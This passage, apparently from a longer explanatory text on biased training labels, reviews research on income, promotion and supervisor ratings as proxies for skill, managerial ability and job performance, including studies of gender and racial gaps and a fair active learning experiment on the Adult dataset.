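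These estimates don't show that income is an unbiased label for mothers, because they measure output, which depends on what an employer lets someone do. Gallen gives the example of an accounting firm that never promotes mothers from checking accounts to recruiting clients. Their pay and output would match, but both would understate what they could do. The measure of hours is also imperfect. The best Danish register lists salaried employees at 37 hours a week unless they log overtime, and American time-use surveys suggest that mothers in full-time jobs work 40 minutes to an hour a day less than fathers. Some of what looks like lower output per hour may therefore reflect shorter hours rather than less skill. In the years with better data on hours, women's estimated output rose from about 93% of men's to 94% and their pay from 86% to 90%, so the gap between output and pay shrank from about seven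 percentage points to four.

Mothers may also work in less productive firms, which would make them look less productive than they are. When Gallen assumed that their firms were 5% less productive, probably the most that the evidence allows, mothers' estimated output rose from 81% to 90% of men's. On that assumption, mothers too would earn less than their output justified.

Results from other countries differ. In *What drives the gender wage gap?*, Sin, Stillman and Fabling (2017) used a decade of tax and business records covering about 67,000 New Zealand firms. They found no statistically significant difference between women's and men's output, yet women's relative pay was 18% lower. The records didn't include hours, so the researchers estimated them from earnings and the minimum wage. Overestimating women's hours would lower both their pay per hour and their output per hour, so the comparison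 between the two is probably more reliable than either figure. The pay shortfall grew with age and with years at the firm. If it had come from employers guessing at women's abilities, it should have shrunk as they got to know them, so Sin and colleagues think prejudice is a more likely cause.

*Female Workers and Firms' Productivity and Wages* (Morikawa, 2025) found no sign that women in Japan earned less than their output justified. Women's pay roughly matched their estimated output in 2015 and 2018. It exceeded their estimated output by 35% in 2021, but Morikawa suspects that the pandemic had cut production at firms that employed many women. The data gave hours only as industry averages, and comparisons within the same firm over time were too imprecise to be conclusive. Morikawa also classifies eight earlier studies, including the American and New Zealand ones. Five found that women earned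 less than their output justified, two found that they earned more, and one found that pay and output were about equal.

Most of this evidence suggests that income understates what women contribute to their employers, but not everywhere and not equally for all women. On Gallen's main estimates, raising every woman's income by the same percentage to correct the label would overstate mothers' output and understate that of childless women. These studies are much less useful if the target is skill, because none of them measured what people could have produced in another job.

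### Errors in reported earnings

The incomes in the Adult dataset come from a survey, so the label can also be wrong about income itself. One person answers for the whole household, and nearly half of all responses are about someone other than the person answering. Some people decline to answer the earnings question, and the Census Bureau fills in the missing amounts with estimates. The share who declined was around 12% to 15% in the 1980s and later reached 25%.

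These errors amount to label bias only if they differ between groups. *Response Error in Earnings* (Kim and Tamborini, 2014) compared the earnings that people reported to a different Census Bureau survey in 2004 with the W-2 forms their employers filed. People with low earnings tended to overstate them and people with high earnings to understate them, and both tendencies were stronger among Black workers than among comparable white workers. Because overstatements and understatements offset each other, a group's average error can look small even when the errors at a particular income are large.

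For a yes-or-no label, errors near the cut-off matter most. The Adult dataset's cut-off of $50,000 was a high income in 1994, especially for Black people. If the pattern that Kim and Tamborini found also held in the earlier survey, a larger share of Black than white high earners would have reported an income below the cut-off, and the label's true positive rate would be lower for Black people. As with the oximeters, the size of the effect would depend on how many people were close to the cut-off.

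Tax records can also be wrong, which makes the pattern less certain. Bollinger, Hokayem and Ziliak (2025), in *The Good, The Bad and The Ugly*, matched the survey behind Adult to Social Security earnings records for 1996 to 2019. When they treated the official records as accurate, they too found that low earners overstated their earnings and high earners understated them. For men, a 10% difference in official earnings corresponded to a difference of only about 8% to 9% in reported earnings. When they allowed for errors in the official records, such as missing cash wages, the pattern disappeared and the survey errors looked random. One of their models estimated that about 35% of the official records contained errors and that another 5% were matched to the wrong person.

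Undeclared wages may also affect the racial difference, because Kim and Tamborini measured errors against official records. Some low-paid workers who seemed to overstate their earnings may have truthfully reported wages that no employer had declared. Bollinger and colleagues estimated errors separately for men and women but not by race, so their results don't show whether the racial difference would disappear too.

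Men's and women's reported earnings differ most clearly in the amount of random error. *The Extent of Measurement Error in Longitudinal Earnings Data*, an older comparison of survey answers with official records, estimated that true differences in earnings accounted for 82% of the variation in men's reports and 92% of the variation in women's. More error in men's answers doesn't by itself change men's average income, but it can put more men on the wrong side of a cut-off. Compared with hours and pay-setting, though, misreporting probably explains little of why men in Adult are about three times as likely as women to be above the cut-off.

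### Relabeling the women in Adult

Nobody knows which people in Adult were highly skilled, so researchers can't directly measure the construct gap in its labels. Li and colleagues instead created a second set of labels to serve as the target construct and treated the original labels as the proxy. In the original data, about a third of the men and about a tenth of the women earned more than $50,000. The researchers relabelled randomly chosen low-earning women as positive until the women's share of positive labels equalled the men's. They took the idea from Jiang and Nachum's mathematical work on biased labels.

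With 300 men and 300 women, these rough proportions would give 100 men and 30 women with high incomes, and the researchers would relabel 70 more women. Under the 2025 definition of label bias, the original label misses 70 of the 100 women who have the target quality and none of the 100 men who do. It has no false positives in either group.

They used these labels to study active learning, in which a program chooses the cases that people should label next. It's a way to save money when labels are expensive, and some researchers have proposed it as a way to make models fairer by collecting more informative data. Li and colleagues compared five strategies:

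- Random sampling picks the next person by chance.
- Uncertainty sampling picks the person about whom the current model is least sure.
- Adaptive sampling sometimes picks from everyone and sometimes only from the group for which the model currently performs worse.
- Adaptive sampling with uncertainty chooses the group in the same way, then takes the person about whom the model is least sure.
- Fair active learning weighs the model's uncertainty about a person against how much their label should improve a measure of fairness.

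Each run began with five labeled men and five labeled women and added one person at a time, up to 200 labels, by which point performance had levelled off. The fairness-aware strategies were designed to equalise men's and women's true positive rates. All five strategies used only the original income labels. The researchers tested the resulting models against both the original labels and the simulated target, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

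Fair active learning worked when judged by the original labels. The model was more accurate for women than for men at first, and the gap shrank as labels were added. On the simulated target, the model was less accurate for women from the start, and the gap grew. True positive rates showed a similar pattern. Women started with the higher rate on the original labels, and after about 80 new labels the strategy had closed the gap and begun to reverse it. On the target, women's rate started lower than men's and fell further behind.

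The strategies that target the worse-off group were thus liable to help the wrong one. Women seemed to be the advantaged group on the original labels because, as Ding and colleagues explain, so few of them earned over $50,000 that a model could be right about most of them by predicting "no". A program that directs its effort to whichever group has the lower accuracy would collect more data about men.

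More data made things worse because the model got better at predicting income. A model that learned the original labels perfectly would identify all 100 men with the target quality but only 30 of the 100 women with it. More labels of the same kind could only bring a model closer to that result.

Similarly, of the five strategies compared, uncertainty sampling had the smallest difference in accuracy between men and women on the original labels but the largest on the simulated target. Someone using the usual test, which measures this difference on the original labels, would therefore have chosen the least fair strategy.

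This reversal is less surprising than it sounds, because much of it follows from how the researchers built the target. Let M be a model's accuracy for men, W its accuracy for women on the original labels and W\* its accuracy for women on the target. Relabeling left the men alone, so M is the same in both tests. Women's lead on the original labels is W − M and men's lead on the target is M − W\*. Add them and M drops out:

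(W − M) + (M − W\*) = W − W\*

The right side depends only on the relabeled women, who are 70 in every 300, or about 23%. If the model correctly marks a share s of low-earning women as low earners, then on average W − W\* = 0.23 × (2s − 1), because relabeling turns the model's answer from correct to wrong for each relabeled woman it marks as a low earner, and from wrong to correct for each one it marks as a high earner. With s at 95%, women's lead on the original labels and men's lead on the new target add up to about 21 percentage points. Shrinking women's lead from 10 points to 4 therefore increases men's lead from about 11 points to 17. If the strategies differ little in s, the one that looks fairest on the original labels must be the least fair on this target.

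Li and colleagues saw a similar reversal in their experiment with offensive tweets, where real annotators supplied both sets of labels. The effect is therefore less likely to be specific to random relabeling, although the researchers deliberately chose the most biased annotators.

The main weakness of the Adult experiment, which the paper concedes, is that its target is a simplifying assumption and not an estimate of skill or economic contribution. The experiment assumes, without observing it, that as many women as men had the quality in question, and the size of the gaps depends on this assumption. If the true shares differed, fewer women would need relabeling, and if the number were small enough, the reversal might disappear.

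Choosing women at random is also unrealistic. It implies that a low-earning student with a weekend job is as likely to have the target quality as a low-earning experienced nurse. The method also assumes that no man's income understates his skill and that nobody's income overstates it. Gallen's results suggest that, if the target were output, the women whose labels most needed changing would be childless and mostly under 40.

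Li and colleagues offer the Adult dataset as an example of a construct gap, but they would have relabeled it the same way to simulate managers who refused raises to 70 of every 100 deserving women.

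## Promotion as a label for managerial ability

Promotion is an imperfect label for managerial ability, though it seems better than income because someone had to decide that the person should manage. Companies also promote people to reward good work, and they often have to guess how someone will do in a job that person has never held. The economists Alan Benson, Danielle Li and Kelly Shue have studied both problems, first in a study of the construct gap between selling and managing, and then in a study of how supervisors judge men's and women's potential.

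### Good salespeople and good managers

In a satirical 1969 book, Peter and Hull wrote that employees tend to rise to their level of incompetence, because organisations promote people for doing their current job well and give little weight to whether they can do the next one. Benson, Li and Shue tested this idea in *Promotions and the Peter Principle* (2019), using records from a company whose software calculates the pay of sales staff. The records cover 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms between 2005 and 2011, and 1,553 of these workers became managers. An earlier version of the study covered 214 firms, according to a 2018 summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, *The Peter Principle Isn't Just Real, It's Costly*.

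Sales work suits this test because the software records each worker's performance in dollars, so nobody has to judge it. Sales managers mostly leave the selling to others and instead set quotas, assign territories, read market research and coach their staff. The researchers therefore measured managers' quality by their effect on their subordinates' sales.

Comparing teams' total sales would have been unfair, since some managers inherit strong teams. The researchers instead compared the same workers under different managers. In simplified form, their equation is

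log(1 + monthly sales) = worker effect + manager effect + firm-and-month effect + experience effect + error

The worker effect measures how much a person usually sells, and the firm-and-month effect measures conditions that affect everyone at the firm, such as a surge in demand. The manager effect, called manager value added, is the average change in sales among workers who move to or from a manager. If a worker who usually sells $100,000 a month sells $110,000 under one manager, in months that are ordinary for the firm, the increase raises that manager's value added.

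This measure is very noisy because sales are irregular and many managers share few workers with other managers. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a worker sells 2.3 times as much under a manager at the 75th percentile as under a typical one, but the researchers acknowledge that noise may exaggerate the spread. Noise could also hide a link between the measure and earlier sales, but it is unlikely to create one.

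In an average month, the firms promoted 0.23% of their sales workers. Doubling a worker's sales, about the difference between the 50th and 67th percentiles, raised the monthly chance of promotion by 0.074 percentage points, or about a third. Being the top seller in a team raised it by a further 0.66 points, controlling for the worker's own sales.

Among salespeople promoted to manager, those with twice the earlier sales had subordinates who each sold 6.1% less on average. In a typical team of five, this difference adds up to almost a third of one worker's sales. The evidence is modest on its own, because the estimate is only 1.9 times its standard error. The estimate was slightly larger and more certain for managers who took over people they had not worked with before. Earlier sales alone explained less than 2% of the variation in measured managerial quality, so it is safer to conclude that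 a sales record is a very weak indicator of managerial ability than that selling well makes someone a bad manager.

A more useful number in the same records was how many colleagues shared the credit for each sale. Workers who shared with more people tended to become better managers, but the firms were less likely to promote them than other workers with the same sales. The firms favoured "lone wolves", who shared no sales, but after promotion lone wolves' subordinates sold about 29% less than those of other new managers. Benson and colleagues call these results suggestive because some of the estimates are not statistically significant. They also can't tell whether teamwork itself matters or whether, for example, people who share sales have more experience with complex products. If a firm began promoting people for collaboration, the number might soon become less informative, since workers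 can add each other's names to their sales.

### Workers the firms only just promoted

All of these comparisons have a selective labels problem, because managerial performance is visible only for workers the firms promoted. A firm might promote most of its top sellers, but promote weak sellers only if they have an obvious gift for leadership. The weak sellers it promotes will probably be good managers, but their performance is little guide to how the weak sellers it passed over would have done as managers.

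The researchers dealt with this by comparing workers who barely qualified for promotion, a method from the economist Gary Becker's work on discrimination. If a firm cares only about managerial quality, strong sellers who barely qualify should be about as good at managing as weak sellers who barely qualify. If the strong sellers are worse, the firm has held them to a lower standard and could improve its management by promoting fewer of them.

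To find these marginal cases, the researchers used the fact that firms promote more people in some months than in others. In a month with many promotions, a firm promotes candidates it would otherwise have passed over. The researchers calculated the promotion rate each worker faced without counting that worker or their teammates, so that one outstanding candidate could not raise it. They also adjusted their measure of managerial quality for each month's conditions at the firm, so that people promoted during a boom would not look like better managers because of it.

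| Earlier sales, compared with colleagues | Value added of marginal managers (log points) | Subordinates' sales compared with the average manager's |
|---|---|---|
| Top third | −0.50 | about 40% lower |
| Middle third | −0.02 | about 2% lower |
| Bottom third | +0.62 | about 85% higher |

The estimates are uncertain, especially in the bottom third, where the standard error is 0.36. But differences this large between the three groups would arise by chance less than 1 time in 200. This is stronger evidence that the firms set a lower bar for good sellers than the simple correlation is.

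The researchers then predicted how well every worker would manage and compared each promoted worker with the best candidate in the same team. Promoting the best candidate would have raised subordinates' sales by about 30%, and even choosing at random among the teammates the firms passed over would have done slightly better than the firms' actual choices. These figures depend on additional assumptions about how the errors are distributed, so they are less secure than the comparison of marginal cases.

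Luck would not explain why people with lower sales managed better, although it could make a good manager look disappointing if top sellers had a lucky year before their promotion and then returned to normal, as some may have. The researchers also found no sign that former top sellers helped in other ways, by selling directly, recruiting more staff or keeping the best ones. They could not check everything a manager does, such as choosing new product lines, and their data did not include profit margins.

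As with health costs, the gap exists even though the records are good. Since the data did not include sex, race or age, the study can't show whether the gap is wider for some groups. It therefore establishes a construct gap in promotion labels, but not label bias.

### Promotion as a reward

The firms may have understood this and promoted their top sellers anyway. Promotion puts people in jobs, but it also rewards them with status, security and usually higher pay. Workers who see that top sellers get promoted have a reason to sell more, and the extra sales might make up for having some worse managers.

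Benson and colleagues found several signs that firms make this trade-off. Sales counted for less in promotions at firms where managers supervise larger teams, so that a bad manager does more damage. Doubling the average team size weakened the link between sales and promotion by almost 30%. Sales also counted for less where commissions and bonuses made up more of workers' pay, which gave them a reason to sell besides promotion. Ignoring sales has a drawback, though, because workers who had outsold a promoted teammate were 23 percentage points less likely to be at the firm a year later than comparable workers who had not.

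The 30% estimate leaves out any harm to motivation from changing the policy, so it indicates how large the benefits of rewarding sellers would have to be to justify the firms' choices. Nobody has measured whether those benefits are that large, so it is unclear whether the firms had the balance right.

The firm's motive matters less for training a model than it might seem. Even if a firm has excellent reasons for promoting its best salesperson, the promotion is still a poor label for managerial ability.

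### The nine-box grid

An employer that doesn't want to promote on current performance alone can ask supervisors to judge who would do well in a bigger job. Shue (2022), in slides for a talk on *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*, describes this as a common solution to the Peter Principle, but adds that potential is "fundamentally imagined and subjective". Using such judgments may narrow the construct gap, but it also leaves more room for assessment bias.

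The second study examines such judgments at a retail chain with more than 4,000 stores. It covers 29,809 management-track employees from 2011 to 2015. Women made up 56% of the chain's entry-level workers, 48% of department managers, 35% of store managers and 14% of district managers. Benson, Li and Shue (2022) explain how the company rated its staff in the working paper *“Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*. The final figures come from the version published by the American Economic Association (AEA), and many of them are in Benson, Li and Shue (2025), *Supplemental Appendix for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*.

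Once a year, supervisors rated each employee's performance and potential as low, medium or high. The two ratings place a person on a three-by-three grid, which many large companies use. Performance refers to past work, such as whether a store manager's departments met their sales targets. Potential refers to what someone could contribute in future, in the same job or another, and the company gave supervisors little guidance on how to judge it. Ratings could be adjusted at district meetings but rarely were. The company did not show employees their ratings, but managers with a vacancy often asked the personnel department for people with strong ratings.

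The company reserved the box for low performance and high potential for new hires, and the researchers left it out. The other eight looked like this:

| Performance | Potential | Share of men | Share of women | Men promoted per year | Women promoted per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 2% | 2% | 35% | 33% |
| Medium | High | 3% | 2% | 21% | 25% |
| High | Medium | 10% | 9% | 25% | 25% |
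| Medium | Medium | 23% | 19% | 17% | 15% |
| Low | Medium | 3% | 3% | 7% | 4% |
| High | Low | 12% | 16% | 8% | 6% |
| Medium | Low | 43% | 47% | 9% | 8% |
| Low | Low | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |

Women were about a third more likely than men to be rated high for performance and low for potential, a combination personnel managers sometimes call "workhorse". Workhorses were slightly less likely to be promoted than people rated low for potential and medium for performance. High performers whose supervisors rated their potential as medium were at least three times as likely to be promoted as workhorses.

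On the three-point scale, women's ratings averaged 0.03 points higher than men's for performance and 0.08 points lower for potential. *Women are less likely than men to be promoted*, an article by Somers from MIT's business school, gives women's potential ratings as 8.3% lower, but the difference in the AEA appendix is 0.083 points, about 6% of the average rating of 1.43.

The company promoted 12.6% of the men and 11.0% of the women each year, so women were 13% less likely to be promoted (Somers has 14%). To find how much of this 1.6-point gap came from the ratings, the researchers calculated how the gap would change if women had the same mix of ratings as men. Potential ratings accounted for 0.9 points, or 55%. Women's better performance ratings narrowed the gap by about 0.16 points.

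Benson, Li and Shue (2025) attribute about half of the gender promotion gap to potential ratings in the abstract that accompanies their published data, *Data and Code for “Potential” and the Gender Promotion Gap*. In an earlier draft of the paper, Benson, Li and Shue (2021), they estimated the share at 30% to 50%. In the 2022 draft, they estimated it at 53% for the overall gap, but 33% when they compared people with similar performance, demographic characteristics and workplaces.

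The HeraldNet column *Working world’s gender gap persists, study confirms* raises the possibility that such a small yearly gap is random. That is very unlikely, because the gap is about six times its standard error. The column's other objection, that the gap may not reflect bias, is harder to answer.

### Whether the potential ratings were accurate

Women's low ratings for potential would be fair if the women who received them went on to perform worse. The researchers therefore compared men and women with the same performance and potential ratings. A year later, the women's performance ratings were 0.033 points higher than the men's.

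That is a small difference on a three-point scale, but potential ratings are themselves weak predictors. Among people with equal performance ratings, those with medium potential scored only 0.091 points higher a year later than those with low potential. Women therefore outscored men with identical ratings by about a third of that amount. In the 2022 working paper, Benson and colleagues found a similar advantage among newly promoted women, whose next rating covered their work in the new job. Supervisors did not seem to learn from this. A year later, they again rated women's potential lower, by 0.048 points, than that of men who had started with the same scores.

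The obvious weakness is that supervisors also produced the later performance ratings. If they rated women generously, perhaps to make up for poor prospects, women would seem to exceed expectations without doing better work. The researchers reply that employees never saw the ratings, so a generous score could not have consoled them. If supervisors were inflating women's scores, one might also expect a high rating to raise women's chances of promotion less than men's, but the researchers found no clear sign of this.

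Sales figures provide a more direct answer. The company had both nine-box ratings and hourly sales for 1,062 employees. It measured sales against goals it set centrally for each location, month and shift. Relative to these goals, women sold about 10% more than men. Their performance ratings were 0.10 points higher than men's, but their potential ratings were 0.12 points lower. This evidence is new in the AEA version. The 2022 draft reported that saleswomen outsold men by about 6%, but described sales workers as a separate group without nine-box ratings.

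The sales figures make it unlikely that supervisors in this group were simply flattering women. But the figures don't show that the women would be better managers, because the first study found that good sellers are, if anything, slightly worse managers. The evidence about managing comes from supervisors' later ratings of the women who were promoted. Someone who distrusts all supervisors' ratings can therefore accept that these women were better at their current jobs and still doubt that the company underestimated their potential. That position requires supervisors to favour women when rating past performance but not when rating potential, which seems strained, but the data don't exclude it.

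Departures could also distort the comparison, since only people who stay receive later ratings. Low performers were the most likely to leave, and this pattern was slightly stronger among men, so departures probably raised the average rating of the men who stayed, rather than lowering it as they would have if the best men had left.

Benson and colleagues also repeated their test of marginal promotions using the promotion rate among people with the same job title at the chain's other locations. They estimate that women who only just got promoted had later performance ratings 0.034 points above others in the same job and year (standard error 0.027), while the equivalent men's ratings were 0.018 points below (standard error 0.021). They conclude that women had to meet a higher standard. However, if the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is only about 1.5 times its standard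 error, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison of all men and women with equal ratings is much more precise and deserves more weight.

### Leave, relocation and the risk of quitting

Supervisors might reasonably count commitment to the company as part of potential. Women took more leave than men, but only by about 0.05 months a year. Judging by how past leave affected ratings, women would have had to take about four extra months to justify the gap in potential ratings. Women were also two to three percentage points less likely than men to leave the company in a given year.

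Some women may have turned promotions down. The company recorded promotions but not offers, so the 2022 working paper separates promotions that required a move to another state from those that did not. Women were 62% less likely than men to get an out-of-state promotion, and potential ratings explained only 12% of that gap. Family circumstances probably explain much more of it. But nine in ten promotions were within the same state. Women were 10% less likely than men to get one of these, and potential ratings explained 77% of the gap. Large gaps also remained among employees over 50, who are less likely to have young children at home.

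Refusals therefore can't explain most of the pattern, but they affect the label. A woman who declines a job in another state appears in the data as not promoted, just like a woman the company never considered. If the target construct is managerial ability, willingness to move is part of the construct gap, and here it differs between men and women.

Men may also have gained from being more willing to quit. In the 2022 working paper, being passed over for promotion raised men's rate of leaving by 32% and women's by 12%. Among top performers, the increases were 40% for men and at most 1.5% for women. Somers gives slightly different figures. Supervisors seem to have known about this. For three years the company recorded each employee's "risk of loss", and 35% of the people rated high-risk left within a year, compared with 21% of those rated low-risk. Men received higher risk ratings than women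 with the same nine-box scores. People with higher risk ratings later received higher potential ratings and better pay, and were more likely to be promoted, but they did not perform better.

Supervisors may therefore have used potential ratings to keep men who might leave. They may also have held on to good women by rating them low. A supervisor who will lose someone through promotion has a reason to understate that person's potential, and runs less risk in doing so if the person is unlikely to quit. The appendix estimates imply that women's potential ratings were 0.11 points below men's in parts of the company where promotion always took people away from their supervisor, and about 0.05 points below where promoted employees always stayed with the same supervisor.

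Accounting for the risk ratings reduces the gap in potential by only 12% to 14%, so the risk explains little of the gap unless the ratings measure it badly. The AEA version proposes stereotyping as a second mechanism, but the evidence for it is less direct, such as the 2022 finding that women received lower potential ratings in counties where fewer women held management jobs.

If a supervisor rates employees' potential higher because they might quit, the ratings still contain assessment bias, even if the supervisor does not have a low opinion of women. The company asked for a judgment of potential, and the supervisor recorded something else that favoured men.

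### Promotion gaps in finance

The nine-box findings come from a single company, and studies of financial firms suggest that the cause may differ elsewhere. In *Gender Promotion Gaps in Knowledge Work*, Bircan, Friebel and Stahl examined personnel records and more than 10,000 investment projects at a financial institution. They found a large promotion gap early in women's careers, and who got to lead project teams was a crucial part of the explanation. This resembles the invented sales company that gave its big accounts to men more than the one whose managers promoted unfairly.

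Ceccarelli, Herpfer and Ongena found that female commercial bankers in America were about 25% less likely to hold senior positions than men at the same bank at the same time. The disparity therefore also exists outside retail, but a difference in rank can't by itself distinguish biased ratings from unequal assignments or earlier career choices. Neither result contradicts the retail study, but they make it risky to assume that correcting supervisors' ratings would fix another employer's promotion labels.

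### Dropping a biased rating or correcting it

If potential ratings are biased against women, the simplest response is to stop using them. In the 2022 working paper, Benson and colleagues estimated what would happen. They fitted an equation that predicted promotions from ratings, sex and other characteristics. They then changed its inputs to represent different policies, keeping the total number of promotions the same, and compared the next performance ratings of the people each policy would favour.

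Ignoring both potential ratings and sex reduced the promotion gap from 1.7 percentage points to 0.6. A gap remained because the equation still used other characteristics, such as age and length of service. But the expected performance of the people promoted fell, because potential ratings contain information about future performance that past performance ratings lack.

The second policy kept the ratings but raised the potential rating of women with top performance scores by one level, unless it was already high. This eliminated the promotion gap and raised the expected performance of the people promoted.

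A simple model explains why a biased rating can still be worth keeping. Let T be a person's true potential and e a random error, and suppose that supervisors subtract a penalty b from every woman's rating:

men's rating = T + e
women's rating = T + e − b

Dropping the rating removes b, but it also discards the rating's information about T. Adding b to women's ratings removes the penalty and keeps that information. This works perfectly only if b is the same for every woman. If some supervisors subtract a lot and others nothing, a uniform correction will raise some women's ratings too much and others too little.

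The researchers tested a cruder adjustment than this. According to the table of boxes, it would raise the ratings of about 25% of women (the 16% with low potential and the 9% with medium). Women's average would rise by about 0.25 points, three times the original gap, which would put it well above men's. Women's better later performance might justify this, but it goes much further than equalizing the average ratings. The adjustment also wouldn't raise the ratings of women with medium performance, who are about two-thirds of the total.

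The estimated gain relies on supervisors' later ratings to measure performance, so it has the weakness already discussed. Supervisors who knew about the adjustment could also cancel it by giving women lower ratings before it was applied. Benson and colleagues use the adjustment to show that a company could gain from removing the bias in ratings while keeping the information, and they don't propose it as a policy to copy.

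Giving women different supervisors doesn't look like an easy alternative. The gender gap in potential ratings was smaller under female managers, but they also gave everyone lower potential ratings, so it's unclear that women would benefit. The company did not assign managers at random, so this comparison is less reliable.

### Both errors in one promotion record

Neither study measures both errors, because the sales data don't identify women and the retail data don't measure managers' effect on their subordinates. But both errors could occur together, for example in a single year's promotions at a retailer like this one.

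A man and a woman might both have top performance ratings, while a colleague performs less well but is good at helping others. The first two are the stronger candidates for promotion because they excel at their current jobs. If this employer has the same construct gap as the sales firms, the colleague might make a better manager than either but will probably be labelled "not promoted", an error unrelated to sex.

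Now suppose that the supervisor rates the man's potential as medium and the woman's as low, although they would manage equally well. At the retail chain, men with his ratings had a 25% chance of promotion that year, and women with hers had a 6% chance. If the company promotes him and not her, he will have a positive label in the data and she will have a negative one. The labels don't show that the supervisor's guess about the future made the difference.

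A model trained on many such records would learn that men who excel at their current jobs, and whose supervisors think well of them, are good managers. It would recommend some excellent salesmen who would manage badly and miss some men with ordinary results who would manage well. It would make these mistakes about women too, but it would also learn to rate women lower than men who perform equally well.

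Removing sex from the model's inputs would not solve this if the inputs still included potential ratings. Based on the AEA figures, a model given only the two ratings would predict a promotion rate for women about 0.74 percentage points below men's (0.90 from potential minus 0.16 from performance), which is nearly half of the actual gap. Given performance ratings alone, it would predict a slightly higher promotion rate for women than for men.

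The two errors can therefore affect women in opposite ways. Where women perform better in their current jobs, as they did at this chain, giving current performance too much weight helps them, while biased potential ratings hold them back. The difference in promotion rates then understates the harm that the ratings do. An employer who used potential ratings as the label instead would have a label meant to measure the right quality, but would be training the model directly on the judgments that held women back.

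## Ratings and output counts as labels for job performance

Supervisors' ratings and output counts seem to be better labels for job performance than income or promotion because they describe the job a person already does, but both can reflect bias. A rating is someone's judgment, so it is open to assessment bias. A count, such as items scanned or days absent, doesn't require anyone to judge the employee, but a prejudiced manager can reduce how much people produce, and even an accurate count will reflect that reduction.

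### Criterion deficiency and criterion contamination

Personnel psychologists worried about labels long before anyone trained a model on personnel files. To check whether an employment test picked good workers, they needed a measure of performance, which they called a criterion. In *Personnel Selection* (1949), Robert Thorndike called the target construct the "ultimate criterion", meaning the complete goal of selecting people for a job, such as everything a salesperson contributes over a career. Nobody has that information when they need it, so employers use an available measure, such as a first-year rating.

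Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, listed four ways a measure of job performance can differ from an ideal one. A deficient measure leaves out part of good performance, and a contaminated measure includes something irrelevant. A distorted measure combines the right elements with the wrong weights. A measure has scale unit bias when equal steps on its scale don't represent equal differences in performance.

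Deficiency is a kind of construct gap. Scanning speed leaves out how a cashier treats customers, however accurately the till records it. Contamination only partly matches assessment bias because it is broader. A supervisor who marks Black employees down contaminates their ratings, but a rich sales territory also contaminates a sales figure, even though nobody has misjudged or misrecorded anything. A construct gap can therefore include both deficiency and contamination. Income, for example, omits some skills and partly reflects how generously an employer pays.

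The older terms also say nothing about groups. Suppose that good performance (T) consists of output (q) and help given to colleagues (h), while a rating (Y) consists of output, a contaminant (z) and random error (e):

T = q + h
Y = q + z + e

Let Δ be the difference between two groups' averages. The random errors average out, so

ΔY − ΔT = Δz − Δh

Contamination distorts a comparison between groups only if the contaminant differs between them, and deficiency does so only if the groups differ in what the measure omits. The two errors can also cancel, so that if women are 2 points more helpful than men, and supervisors ignore helpfulness but overrate women's output by 2 points, the difference in average ratings will be correct by coincidence.

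Leaving part of a job out of a performance measure can change how groups compare. Pulakos, White and colleagues (1989), in *Examination of Race and Sex Effects on Performance Ratings*, studied ratings of 8,642 American soldiers in their first term of service. McKay and McDaniel (2006), in *A Reexamination of Black–White Mean Differences in Work Performance*, report that White soldiers in that study had higher ratings for technical skill and effort and for personal discipline, but Black soldiers had higher ratings for military bearing. Leaving bearing out of the overall measure would make Black soldiers look worse, even if every rating were fair.

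### How much of a rating reflects the employee

Scullen, Mount and Goff (2000), in *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings*, estimated how much of the variation in ratings comes from the person rated. They had two samples of managers, each rated on three aspects of performance by two bosses, two peers, two subordinates and themselves. Having several raters and several scores from each makes it possible to separate the sources of variation. High scores from every rater probably reflect the manager's performance, while high scores from only one rater on all three aspects probably reflect that rater's habits. If the two bosses agree with each other but not with the peers and subordinates, that suggests a perspective specific to bosses. Variation that follows no pattern is treated as random error.

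| Source of variation | 2,350 managers | 2,142 managers |
|---|---|---|
| The rater's own habits | 62% | 53% |
| The manager's performance, general and specific | 21% | 25% |
| Random error | 11% | 18% |

The rater's perspective accounted for most of the small remainder. A rating therefore depended at least twice as much on who gave it as on how the manager performed.

A boss who is generous to everyone favours no group, so most of this is not label bias. Some of it may not be error either, because the method counts as habit anything that only one rater's scores have in common, which could include something that only that rater saw. In *Rater source factors represent important subcomponents of the criterion construct space, not rater bias* (2008), Lance, Hoffman and colleagues similarly argue that bosses, peers and subordinates may have different but equally valid perspectives on the same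 person. For example, a manager who bullies subordinates may be charming to superiors. In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010), Hoffman and co-authors attributed more of the variation to perspective, and less to general performance, than earlier researchers had.

A related worry is halo, the tendency for a rater's overall impression to influence every separate score. People rated highly on one aspect of performance tend to be rated highly on others, and halo may be part of the reason. Viswesvaran and Ones (2000), in *Perspectives on Models of Job Performance*, conclude from the research that individual raters' halo can't explain all of the overlap, so some of it probably reflects people who are good at several things.

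Employers usually have only one supervisor's rating of each employee. The standard check on such ratings is interrater reliability, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same employees. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the average at 0.52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. On the usual assumptions, about half of the variation in one supervisor's ratings would not be shared with a second supervisor's. A single rater's scores are more consistent with each other than with someone else's, so an employer who checks only one supervisor's consistency will overestimate how reliable the ratings are.

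Later estimates are mostly higher. Average reliability is 0.65 in studies where both raters directly supervised the employee, which excludes pairs such as a supervisor and a more senior manager who rarely sees the work. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, combined 132 samples with a method that stops a few large studies from dominating the result. They found a reliability of 0.68 for nonmanagerial jobs and advise against using one average because reliability depends on the job. Scullen and colleagues studied ratings of managers that were meant for the managers' development, and those ratings may therefore be a poor guide to a shop's annual appraisals.

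Averaging several supervisors' ratings raises reliability. If it is 0.52 for one supervisor, the standard formula gives 0.68 for the average of two and 0.81 for the average of four. But a prejudice that the supervisors share also raises reliability. For example, if ratings have a variance of 1, half from performance and half from each supervisor's quirks, two supervisors' ratings correlate at 0.5. If both supervisors then take one point off everyone in a group that makes up half the staff and performs as well as the rest, the penalty adds 0.25 to the variance, all of it shared. The correlation rises to 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6, even though the ratings now measure performance less accurately.

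### The same employee rated by Black and white supervisors

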